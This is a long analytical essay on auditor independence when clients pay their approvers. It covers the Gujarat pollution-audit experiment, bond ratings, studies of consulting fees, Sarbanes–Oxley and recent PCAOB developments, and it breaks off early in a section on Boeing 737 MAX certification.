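The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from real auditors whose reports had legal consequences. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

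The system had several of the usual safeguards. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and they reported paying about $480 for an audit. Taking all the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking them all.

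Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 plants, which they picked at random from 473 around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The experiment lasted two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. It was a fixed $900 or so, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
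- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned about $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

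The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
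| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' compliant readings over back-checks', all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance across all pollutants by about 80%.

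In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at a plant that was paying them, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Comparing these firms' readings with the back-checks gives a less certain estimate, because far fewer readings are available.

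The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so honest reports gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to cut pollution. The average also depends on a few very high readings at plants without the reform, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction.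 Duflo and her colleagues thought those readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations.

### Which parts of the Gujarat reform worked

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so randomisation cannot show what each part achieved. Some of the other evidence helps.

The accuracy bonus probably had an effect of its own. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just when the bonus began. Anything else that changed at the reformed plants then would look the same in the data. But auditors there had reported more pollution from the start of the experiment, before the bonus began, so the rest of the package must have worked without it.

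There is also tentative evidence that a real risk of being caught by a back-check makes auditors more honest even when the client pays them. Some auditors who worked for unreformed plants learned during the surprise visits that the colleges might check those plants too. Their reports on those plants became more accurate, although the plants still chose and paid them.

The higher fee alone would probably not have achieved much. If auditors had become more honest because they had more money, the same firms would have improved at both kinds of plant. On average, a firm that had been skipping measurements would also have been worse off taking them, since it would have spent about $520 more per plant and received about $420 more in fees. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

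There is no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment, only good reasons to think that they need each other. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, audit firms would compete to be known as lenient. If the regulator assigned auditors but let plants negotiate the fee, plants could offer too little to pay for the measurements. Without checks, an auditor could also take a bribe under either arrangement. The experiment shows that auditors misreport when the audited party chooses them, pays them and faces little risk of exposure, and that changing all three makes the same auditors far more honest, but it does not show that changing who pays would be enough.

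Gujarat's auditors also seem to have had a different problem from the one in Moore's experiments. An auditor who reports a reading he never took knows he made it up and can stop as soon as it no longer pays, but an accountant who has talked himself into an optimistic valuation has no unbiased figure of his own to return to. Back-checks suit work that a second person can measure again, and would be harder to apply to an approval that depends mainly on opinion.

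### Bond ratings when the borrower pays

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They don't formally approve a bond, but a poor rating raises the borrower's interest costs, and some investors aren't allowed to hold bonds below a certain grade. The agencies originally charged investors for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

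*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, worth roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The comparison with Moody's rules out changes that affected all bonds as the cause. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fee was responsible.

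However, a company may share private information with an agency it pays, and the agency may then give a higher rating because it knows more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports evidence for this explanation. Where an agency paid by issuers was more optimistic, the company's later profits tended to be higher. After agencies switched to charging issuers, their ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those of agencies that investors paid. Both studies could be right, since an agency can learn more from its clients and still rate them more favourably than that information justifies.

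In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Disney, for example, had a $2.25 billion credit line in 2005 on which a downgrade from A+ to A would cost it nothing, while a further step down to A− would cost up to about $225,000 a year. A rating agency that considers only credit risk should ignore that difference. But when a downgrade was one standard deviation more expensive for the client, the agencies were 26% less likely to make it in a given quarter. The effect was stronger for clients likely to bring in more profit.

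Better information probably doesn't explain this result. It holds within the life of a single loan, after both sides have agreed on the terms, and for companies hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, which could hardly have hidden their troubles. Among companies with the same rating, those that would lose more money from a downgrade were closer to default by a standard measure, so their ratings were too generous. Herpfer and Maturana concede that each of their tests, taken alone, could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that fits them all.

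Both rating studies suggest that the bias has a modest effect on each decision. A difference of a fifth of a rating category will not bring down a sound company, and the agencies still made most of the downgrades they would otherwise have made. In Gujarat, where almost nobody checked, the distortion was very large. The size of the bias seems to depend heavily on how easily an approver can get away with it.

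### The reputation argument

Economists who doubt that fees corrupt auditors usually start from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981). An existing client is worth more to an auditor than a new one because the auditor has already paid to learn its business. This gives the client some power over the auditor. But an auditor caught cheating for one client may lose others too. The profits from those other clients therefore serve as collateral against cheating, and a large firm has much more to lose than a small one.

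A simple version makes the logic clearer. Suppose an auditor has *N* equally valuable clients, and one of them will leave unless it gets an improper approval. If the auditor agrees, someone discovers it with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the other clients then leave. Refusing is the better choice when

*p* × *f* × (*N* − 1) > 1.

If discovery would make half of the other clients leave, an auditor with 101 clients should refuse whenever the chance of discovery is above 2%. With five clients, the chance has to be above 50%. An auditor with a single client has no other clients to lose, so no chance of discovery is high enough to deter him.

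Enron doesn't fit this argument easily. It brought in so little of Andersen's revenue that even a 1% chance of discovery should have made the firm refuse, if exposure would drive away its other clients. But a partner whose career depends on one client is closer to the auditor with *N* = 1, and he shares the loss of the firm's reputation with thousands of colleagues.

If that were generally true, local offices would go easy on their biggest clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found the opposite. Among companies that might be in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, which is an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, which left them less room to manage their earnings. The paper attributes both results to offices protecting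 their reputations. This is evidence for DeAngelo, but it describes the average office, and a few offices like Andersen's in Houston could still be exceptions.

The argument also depends on the approver knowing that she is cheating. An auditor who sincerely believes in an optimistic valuation sees no risk to her reputation, so she has nothing to weigh against the fee.

A reputation for strictness also helps an auditor only if clients have a reason to want a strict auditor. A company that needs investors' money may pay extra for one because investors may want it. A plant in Gujarat mostly needed a report that would keep the regulator away, so a reputation for leniency was valuable to an auditor there. But Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that Gujarat audit firms known for accuracy could charge more.

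Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies' reluctance to impose expensive downgrades was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, with no sign that the 2008 financial crisis or the settlements that followed reduced it. The two firms that dominate the market both paid large settlements to the US government over the inflated ratings of mortgage securities that contributed to the crisis, and both renewed their commitment to rating quality. The reputation argument should apply easily to these firms, because they dominate the market and their business depends on investors believing them.

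They also found a likely reason. The banks that made the loans charged higher interest where the agency's conflict was worse, so they had noticed the problem. The banks were also more likely to sell those loans, and sold them sooner. The mutual funds and other investors who bought them did not demand the same compensation. An agency keeps its reputation with buyers who don't notice its bias, and the banks that do notice can sell the loans.

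### Consulting fees and audit quality

Most statistical research on auditors examines the narrower question of whether they are more lenient with clients that also buy non-audit services from them. American companies had to start disclosing these fees after the SEC changed its rules in 2000, and a burst of studies followed.

An early study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) supported the critics. *Non-audit service fees and audit quality* (Lim and Tan, 2008), which reviews this research, cites it as evidence that companies paying their auditors more for non-audit services were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts and had higher discretionary accruals. Discretionary accruals are the accruals that a statistical model cannot explain by a company's ordinary business, so researchers treat large ones as a sign that managers have been adjusting profits. Two later groups of researchers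 examined the same two signs and did not find a link with non-audit fees.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used going-concern opinions instead. These are a good test in one respect, because a client in trouble strongly wants to avoid a public warning that could scare off its lenders. They found no significant association between auditors' willingness to issue the warning and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They concluded that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs what an auditor might gain by giving in. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also reports no link with non-audit fees, but finds that companies paying higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning.

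Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared the fees paid to auditors by companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1995 and 2000 with those paid by similar companies that did not. If consulting work corrupts auditors, the companies with bad accounts should have bought more of it, but they had not bought more of the major types of service, including the internal audit work that Andersen did for Enron. They had spent more only on a miscellaneous group of services that made up less than 5% of total fees.

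Investors seem to be more suspicious than these results warrant. Two studies cited by Lim and Tan found that share prices respond less to profit announcements from companies that pay their auditors high non-audit fees, which suggests that investors trust those figures less. Lim and Tan suggest that consulting fees may make auditors look less independent while having little or no effect on how independent they are.

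Their own results complicate this. They separated auditors who specialise in a client's industry from those who don't, on the theory that specialists have more reputation to protect and learn more from consulting work. Among 1,692 observations of financially distressed companies in 2000 and 2001, specialists issued more going-concern opinions to clients that bought more non-audit services, but non-specialists did not. A study that combines the two groups could therefore find no effect of fees, even though higher fees go with better audits by specialists and no better, or even worse, audits by non-specialists. The evidence for this distinction is patchy, because it made no difference to discretionary accruals.

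More recent work slightly favours the critics. In *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, Biswas, Griffin and Lont (2025) grouped companies to reduce the effect of measurement errors and found that higher non-audit fees lowered the share receiving going-concern opinions around 2002. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange also found fewer such opinions where non-audit fees were higher, but the auditors in those cases made fewer mistakes about which clients would fail. The opinions they did not issue may therefore have been mostly for companies that would have survived.

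### Why fee correlations cannot settle causation

None of these researchers could assign fees at random. Companies decide how much consulting to buy, and those that buy a lot differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts. A fast-growing company may need more advice and have more complicated transactions, which would make consulting look harmful. A company with something to hide may avoid buying services from its auditor so as not to attract attention, which would mask any harm consulting does. Causation can also run in the other direction, since auditors do more work on a client that might fail and charge more for it. This probably explains why higher audit fees go with more warnings.

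The measures of audit quality are also crude. Restatements reveal only errors that someone later discovered, so a lenient auditor counts as a good one if its leniency never came to light. Going-concern opinions concern companies that may soon fail and stop paying fees, so auditors have little reason to protect them. An auditor has much more reason to be lenient with a healthy client that uses aggressive accounting and is likely to pay fees for years. Measuring a single year's fees also leaves out what auditors hope to earn later, such as the $100 million a year that Andersen's partners foresaw from Enron.

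A deeper problem is that the client paid every auditor in these samples. The studies compare auditors who receive large extra fees with auditors who receive small ones, but the client can dismiss any of them. If the risk of dismissal makes them all somewhat lenient to the same degree, comparing the two groups won't reveal it. DeFond and Kinney therefore provide decent evidence that consulting fees add little to any existing bias, but almost none on whether auditors would be stricter if someone else hired and paid them.

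Gujarat shows that these two questions can have very different answers. A researcher who looked only at plants that paid their own auditors might have found that the more accurate auditors charged more, and concluded that larger payments from clients go with more honest reports. That could have been true within the sample even though letting plants choose and pay their auditors was producing false reports across the state.

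## What Sarbanes–Oxley requires and what it left alone

After Enron, Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors, an arrangement that Duflo and her colleagues later ended for plants in Gujarat. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed on July 30, 2002, limits what else an auditor may sell to a client, requires a committee of the company's directors to hire and pay the auditor, and sets up a board to inspect auditors' work. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* notes that some people call it the most far-reaching securities law since those that followed the 1929 crash.

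### A board to inspect auditors

Before 2002, American audit firms largely regulated themselves, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Title I of the act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every firm that audits a public company must register with the board, which writes auditing and independence standards, inspects firms and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest at least every three years, and must publish a report each time. The 2002 text let it fine a firm up to $15 million for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent violations, or revoke the firm's registration.

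Inspections address the self-interest threat by raising the chance that an improper approval is discovered, which is *p* in the simple model of an auditor with *N* clients. They don't change who pays the auditor.

Congress also tried to stop audit firms from capturing the board that oversees them. As later amended, the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* gives the board five full-time members. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants, and no member may take money from an audit firm except a fixed pension. The board is a nonprofit corporation outside the government, and only an act of Congress can dissolve it.

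Its money comes mainly from a levy on public companies in proportion to their stock market value. CFO Dive put the levy for 2026 at $306 million. Stockbrokers pay part of that, so a company with 0.1% of the total market value would owe a little less than $306,000. A company cannot lower its bill by complaining about a strict inspection, and audit firms contribute only registration and annual fees. The levy resembles the central pool in Gujarat, except that it pays for inspectors instead of auditors.

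The board is much less independent of the SEC, which appoints its members, must approve its budget and rules, and can cancel its penalties. The SEC can also, by rule, relieve the board of responsibility for enforcing any part of the law. Congress let the SEC remove members only for specified kinds of misconduct, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010.

### Rules for auditors, directors and managers

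Most of the act's other main rules correspond to one or more of the threats in the accountants' code.

| Section | What it requires | Main threat it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | Auditors may not sell audit clients bookkeeping, financial systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management, investment banking or legal services | Self-review, advocacy |
| 202 | The audit committee must approve all audit work and any remaining non-audit services in advance | Self-interest |
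| 203 | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the audit after five years in a row | Familiarity |
| 206 | A firm may not audit a company if one of its top executives worked on that audit for the firm in the year before it began | Familiarity, self-interest |
| 301 | An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Intimidation |
| 302, 906 | The chief executive and finance chief certify the accounts | None directly; deters fraud by managers |
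| 303 | Executives and directors may not coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor to make the accounts misleading | Intimidation |
| 404 | Managers assess the company's financial controls and the auditor reports on their assessment | None directly; exposes weak controls |
| 806 | Companies may not punish employees who report suspected fraud | Intimidation |

The ban in section 201 covers only an audit firm's own audit clients, so the firm may sell consulting to anyone else. It may also sell tax advice to an audit client if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. The committee can approve services late if the company did not recognise them as non-audit work at the time and they cost no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year.

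Section 301 is the closest the act comes to changing who hires the auditor. The board's audit committee settles disputes between the auditor and managers, and the company must pay whatever the committee considers appropriate for the audit. Committee members may accept their pay as directors but no consulting or advisory fees from the company. They must also give employees a way to complain anonymously about the accounts. These rules protect an auditor from a finance chief who threatens to dismiss her, but they protect her less when everyone at the company would rather not hear bad news, because the directors also suffer if the share price falls.

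Under section 302, executives certify that, to their knowledge, the accounts "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition. The certificate does not mention accounting rules, so an executive can follow every rule and still sign a false certificate. Section 906 adds prison terms of up to 10 years for knowingly certifying a non-compliant report and up to 20 for doing so wilfully, but neither penalty applies to an executive who has persuaded himself that the accounts are fair.

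### The Enron audit under the new rules

Some of what happened at Enron would now be illegal under Sarbanes–Oxley. Andersen could not have done Enron's internal audit work, and Lord Wakeham could not have stayed on the audit committee while Enron paid him for consulting. Section 802 would also have made the shredding easier to prosecute. It requires auditors to keep their working papers for five years and makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one the person only expects. Andersen's conviction was overturned partly because of a missing link to a particular proceeding, which would have mattered less under Section 802.

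Two less famous sections might have mattered more at Enron. According to *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, Andersen found $51 million of problems in Enron's 1997 accounts and proposed corrections that would have cut the year's profit from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Section 401 now requires a company's accounts to include every material correction its auditor identifies, and section 204 requires the auditor to show the audit committee important written exchanges with managers, such as a list of uncorrected differences. An auditor who wants to please a client can still decide that a correction is not material, but that would be hard to justify for a correction worth almost half of a year's profit.

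It is less clear whether Andersen could have advised on the Raptors. Section 201 bans services "related to the accounting records or financial statements" of a client, and a strict regulator might have applied that ban to helping design the Raptors. But an auditor has to discuss with a client how to account for a complicated transaction, and the line between discussing the transaction and designing it is vague. If the work counted as permitted advice, section 202 would have left the decision to Enron's audit committee, which would probably have agreed, given how the directors welcomed Andersen's wide role.

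The rules meant to limit familiarity between auditors and their clients would have changed almost nothing at Enron. David Duncan took over the Enron audit in 1997, so a five-year limit would have let him finish the 2001 audit, and Enron went bankrupt before the end of that year. His successor would probably have come from the same Houston office and depended just as much on Enron's fees. The one-year cooling-off period in section 206 would not have applied to Richard Causey, who had left Andersen for Enron years earlier, or to Sherron Watkins, who did not hold one of the top jobs it covers.

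Section 303 might not have stopped Enron from having Carl Bass removed, though that seems like the sort of thing it should prevent. The section forbids only fraudulent influence, coercion, manipulation or deception meant to make the accounts materially misleading, and only the SEC can bring a civil case under it. A manager who tells an audit firm that its specialist is too rigid can plausibly claim to want a better one. The section applies more clearly to Chewco, where Enron's executives would have broken it if they hid the cash collateral from Andersen to get the accounts approved.

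Section 806, which lets an employee recover his job and lost pay, might have given Bass some protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the section also covers employees of a public company's contractors, which include its audit firm. Bass would have had to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting fraud or a breach of securities rules, and that Andersen punished him for it. Losing one client's work while keeping his job and salary might not have counted as punishment. Watkins would have had a stronger claim, because she worked for Enron and warned its chairman directly.

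Certification would have required Enron's chief executive and Andrew Fastow to sign for the accounts personally. Fastow's signature would have been a weak safeguard because he was making millions from the partnerships. The chief executive could have cited Andersen's approval as evidence that he believed the accounts.

Inspections would have been the biggest change. The PCAOB picks audits to review largely by risk, and Andersen's reviewers had put Enron in their highest risk category. But before the autumn of 2001, the Houston team's inaccurate memos would have misled any inspector who did not also talk to Bass.

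### What Congress left alone

**Companies still pay their auditors.** The arrangement goes back to the 1930s. POGO recounts a 1933 hearing where the accountant Arthur Carter urged Congress to entrust compulsory audits to private accountants. A senator asked who audited the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." Defenders of the arrangement now point more to the audit committee, which they say represents the shareholders and knows what expertise the audit needs.

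POGO thinks the act left the basic conflict intact, and it has some evidence that the conflict still affects individual partners. In 2014, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) partners told an auditor in Silicon Valley that to advance he should build relationships "where the client would never want to leave PwC". Robert Conway, a former partner at a major firm, wrote in 2020 that a partner's list of clients is the main source of his job security. Section 301 moved the power to dismiss an audit firm from managers to directors, but if a partner's career depends on one client, losing that client hurts him whoever makes the decision. POGO asked five large audit firms and a trade group how to eliminate the conflict, and none answered.

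**Sarbanes–Oxley does not require companies to rotate audit firms.** In section 207, Congress ordered the Government Accountability Office to study mandatory rotation. The office concluded in 2003 that it might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, because a new firm costs more at first and lacks the old firm's knowledge of the company. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 but dropped it after the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid it. The European Union has required rotation since 2016, usually after ten years.

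An auditor's successor has little reason to expose anything if the same client chooses and pays it too. This weakens the argument for rotation, which is that an auditor will be more careful if a competitor is going to see its work. In Gujarat, a three-year limit did not prevent widespread false readings.

**The act does not require the employees who prepare the accounts to be independent.** They could hardly be, since the accounts are the company's own statement about itself and its managers know the most about its transactions. Congress instead tried to deter dishonesty with penalties. In addition to the certificates, section 304 makes the chief executive and finance chief repay a year of bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct leads to a restatement. But companies may still pay accounting staff according to reported profits, and under section 404 the managers who run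 the financial controls also assess whether those controls work.

### Costs and effects on audit quality

Section 404 has drawn the most complaints about cost. The SEC predicted in 2003 that the managers' part would cost the average company $91,000 a year. In 2005, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million. The comparison exaggerates the SEC's mistake, because the SEC's estimate left out auditors' fees and the surveyed companies were much larger than average. Still, the expense was serious for small companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the auditor's part.

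Peter Iliev, a finance researcher, used an earlier exemption to measure the effects of section 404. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay complying, so he compared companies on either side of that threshold. Those that complied reported their profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but for small companies the costs outweighed the benefits and their market value fell. His results cover the first years, when companies were still building their systems, and provide little evidence about large companies, which can spread the cost over more business.

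Critics sometimes quote much larger sums. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, told Congress in February 2026 that disclosure rules divert $2.7 billion a year to lawyers, accountants and consultants, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Chairman Atkins Advocates for Streamlined Disclosure Requirements in Congressional Testimony* (2026). That figure covers the SEC's whole disclosure system, so it doesn't measure the cost of Sarbanes–Oxley alone.

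The evidence suggests that audit quality improved after Sarbanes–Oxley, but the improvement is hard to attribute to particular rules. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after 2002 companies managed their profits less through accruals and more through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts at the end of a quarter. An auditor usually has no grounds to object to those decisions, so managers may have switched to a method that the law did not cover. The scandals, the prosecutions and the end of the stock market boom could also have made companies more cautious.

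Phillip Lamoreaux's study of foreign auditors gives cleaner evidence about inspections. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States, and others refused. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients managed their reported profits less. Countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the tentative evidence from Gujarat's back-checks.

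Inspections work less well if auditors know which files the inspectors will open. In 2019 KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after its senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The SEC compared this to "stealing the exam". KPMG got some of the information from people it had hired away from the board. Section 206 requires a cooling-off period when someone moves from an auditor to its client, but not when someone moves from the board to an auditor.

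### The attempt to abolish the board

Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump administration, proposed merging the PCAOB's functions into the SEC. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that would have done so, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The bill would also have ended the levy, according to Accounting Today's *House finance budget bill nixes PCAOB, curbs CFPB funding*, leaving the SEC to inspect auditors without that money.

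CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* notes that Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee said the merger would save about $771 million over ten years. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, told senators that the claimed effect on the deficit was a "contrivance". The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority only if the bill's provisions really concern the budget. Flook (2025) reported in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* that the Senate parliamentarian ruled on June 19 that the merger did not qualify. It would have needed 60 votes, and the final law left it out.

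The SEC has since used its existing powers to change the board, and has replaced all but one of the members. In January 2026 it approved a budget of $362 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4%. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes Atkins saying the levy "functions as a tax" on public companies. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* forecast that staff would fall from 864 to 817 over the year. In November the board approved a lower budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent when Umesh (2026) reported it in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

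Enforcement has slowed much more than the budget has shrunk. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five afterwards. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties came from cases completed under Williams. A departing chair may hurry to finish cases, which would exaggerate the drop, but the drop is very large.

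Demetrios Logothetis became chairman in February 2026 and says he wants to get "back to the basics" of rigorous auditing. Under him, the board has planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

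None of this proves that audit firms have captured the board, since an elected government may sincerely think its predecessor regulated auditors too heavily. But audit firms did not need to pay or threaten the board to get a less demanding regulator, because Congress had given the SEC control of the board's budget and membership.

### Inspection results

The most widely quoted measure of auditors' performance is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor approved the accounts or the financial controls without enough evidence. The Big Four's latest results, which the board published on August 13, 2026, are their best in years (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

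| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, including many small ones, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

The deficiency rate is a weak measure of auditor independence. An auditor can collect too little evidence because he is overworked or badly trained, and one who collects enough can still interpret it in the client's favor. The PCAOB's *Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the firms' trade group, says that inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment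 of a firm.

The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. For the Big Four, it was 12% in 2020 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Audits probably did not become twice as bad in those two years, so the fall of more than half in the rate between 2024 and 2025 may overstate how much they improved.

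CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the firms' audits probably did not improve as much as the results suggest. Had earlier progress continued, the combined deficiency rate for 2025 would have been 14% to 17%. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance of such a large fall happening by luck. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the board may have changed which audits it chose to inspect. A year earlier, the board published a staff study explaining the improvement, but it published none this time.

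The post also describes the dates of the reports as suspicious. The previous year's four reports were all dated the same day in February. The new ones for Deloitte and KPMG are dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report, and it can then ask the SEC to review the final one. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board, or less likely the SEC, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed, but it labels this as speculation.

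Some evidence suggests the improvement is real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The board's acting chair reported better preliminary findings in 2025, before most of the new members arrived. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, though they have less political influence than the Big Four. But a more lenient board would also have produced better results at all six firms. I can't judge whether the improvement is real without the drafts, which the act keeps confidential.

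Audit committees can ask their auditors what the draft reports contained, because neither the act nor the board's rules prohibit a firm from telling its clients. Congress could probably subpoena the drafts. Investors, whom the board exists to protect, have no right to see them.

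## How Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of American aircraft manufacturers to act on its behalf, and they do much of the work of checking airliners against the safety rules. Unlike auditors, they work for the company they are checking. Boeing's employees did most of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified on March 8, 2017.

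On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both times, a faulty sensor set off software that pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

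The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is a narrower study of how the FAA certified the flight controls. The FAA requested it from a team drawn from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and FAA staff who had not worked on the MAX. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the internal watchdog of the FAA's parent, the Transportation Department, published *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* in February 2021. Opposition politicians, foreign regulators and a department's own watchdog have different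 reasons to be harsh or lenient, so the points on which they agree are fairly reliable.

### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for that finding to a qualified private person, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years.

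Under the older system, the FAA appointed designees individually. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. Boeing paid the designees who worked there, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who supervised their work. An engineer who had served under both the old and new systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to know "we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

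In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took four years to introduce fully. Under an ODA, the agency authorises a company, and the company appoints and manages the members of its own unit, who act for the FAA. Because Boeing had long experience with delegation, the FAA took little part in choosing Boeing's unit members. The inspector general warned as early as 2011 that the programme had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving unit members.

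A finding normally goes through these steps:

1. Boeing and the FAA settle which rules apply to the design and draw up certification plans, which set out how Boeing will show that it complies.
2. The FAA decides which findings to keep for its own engineers and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's designers produce the drawings, analyses and test results.
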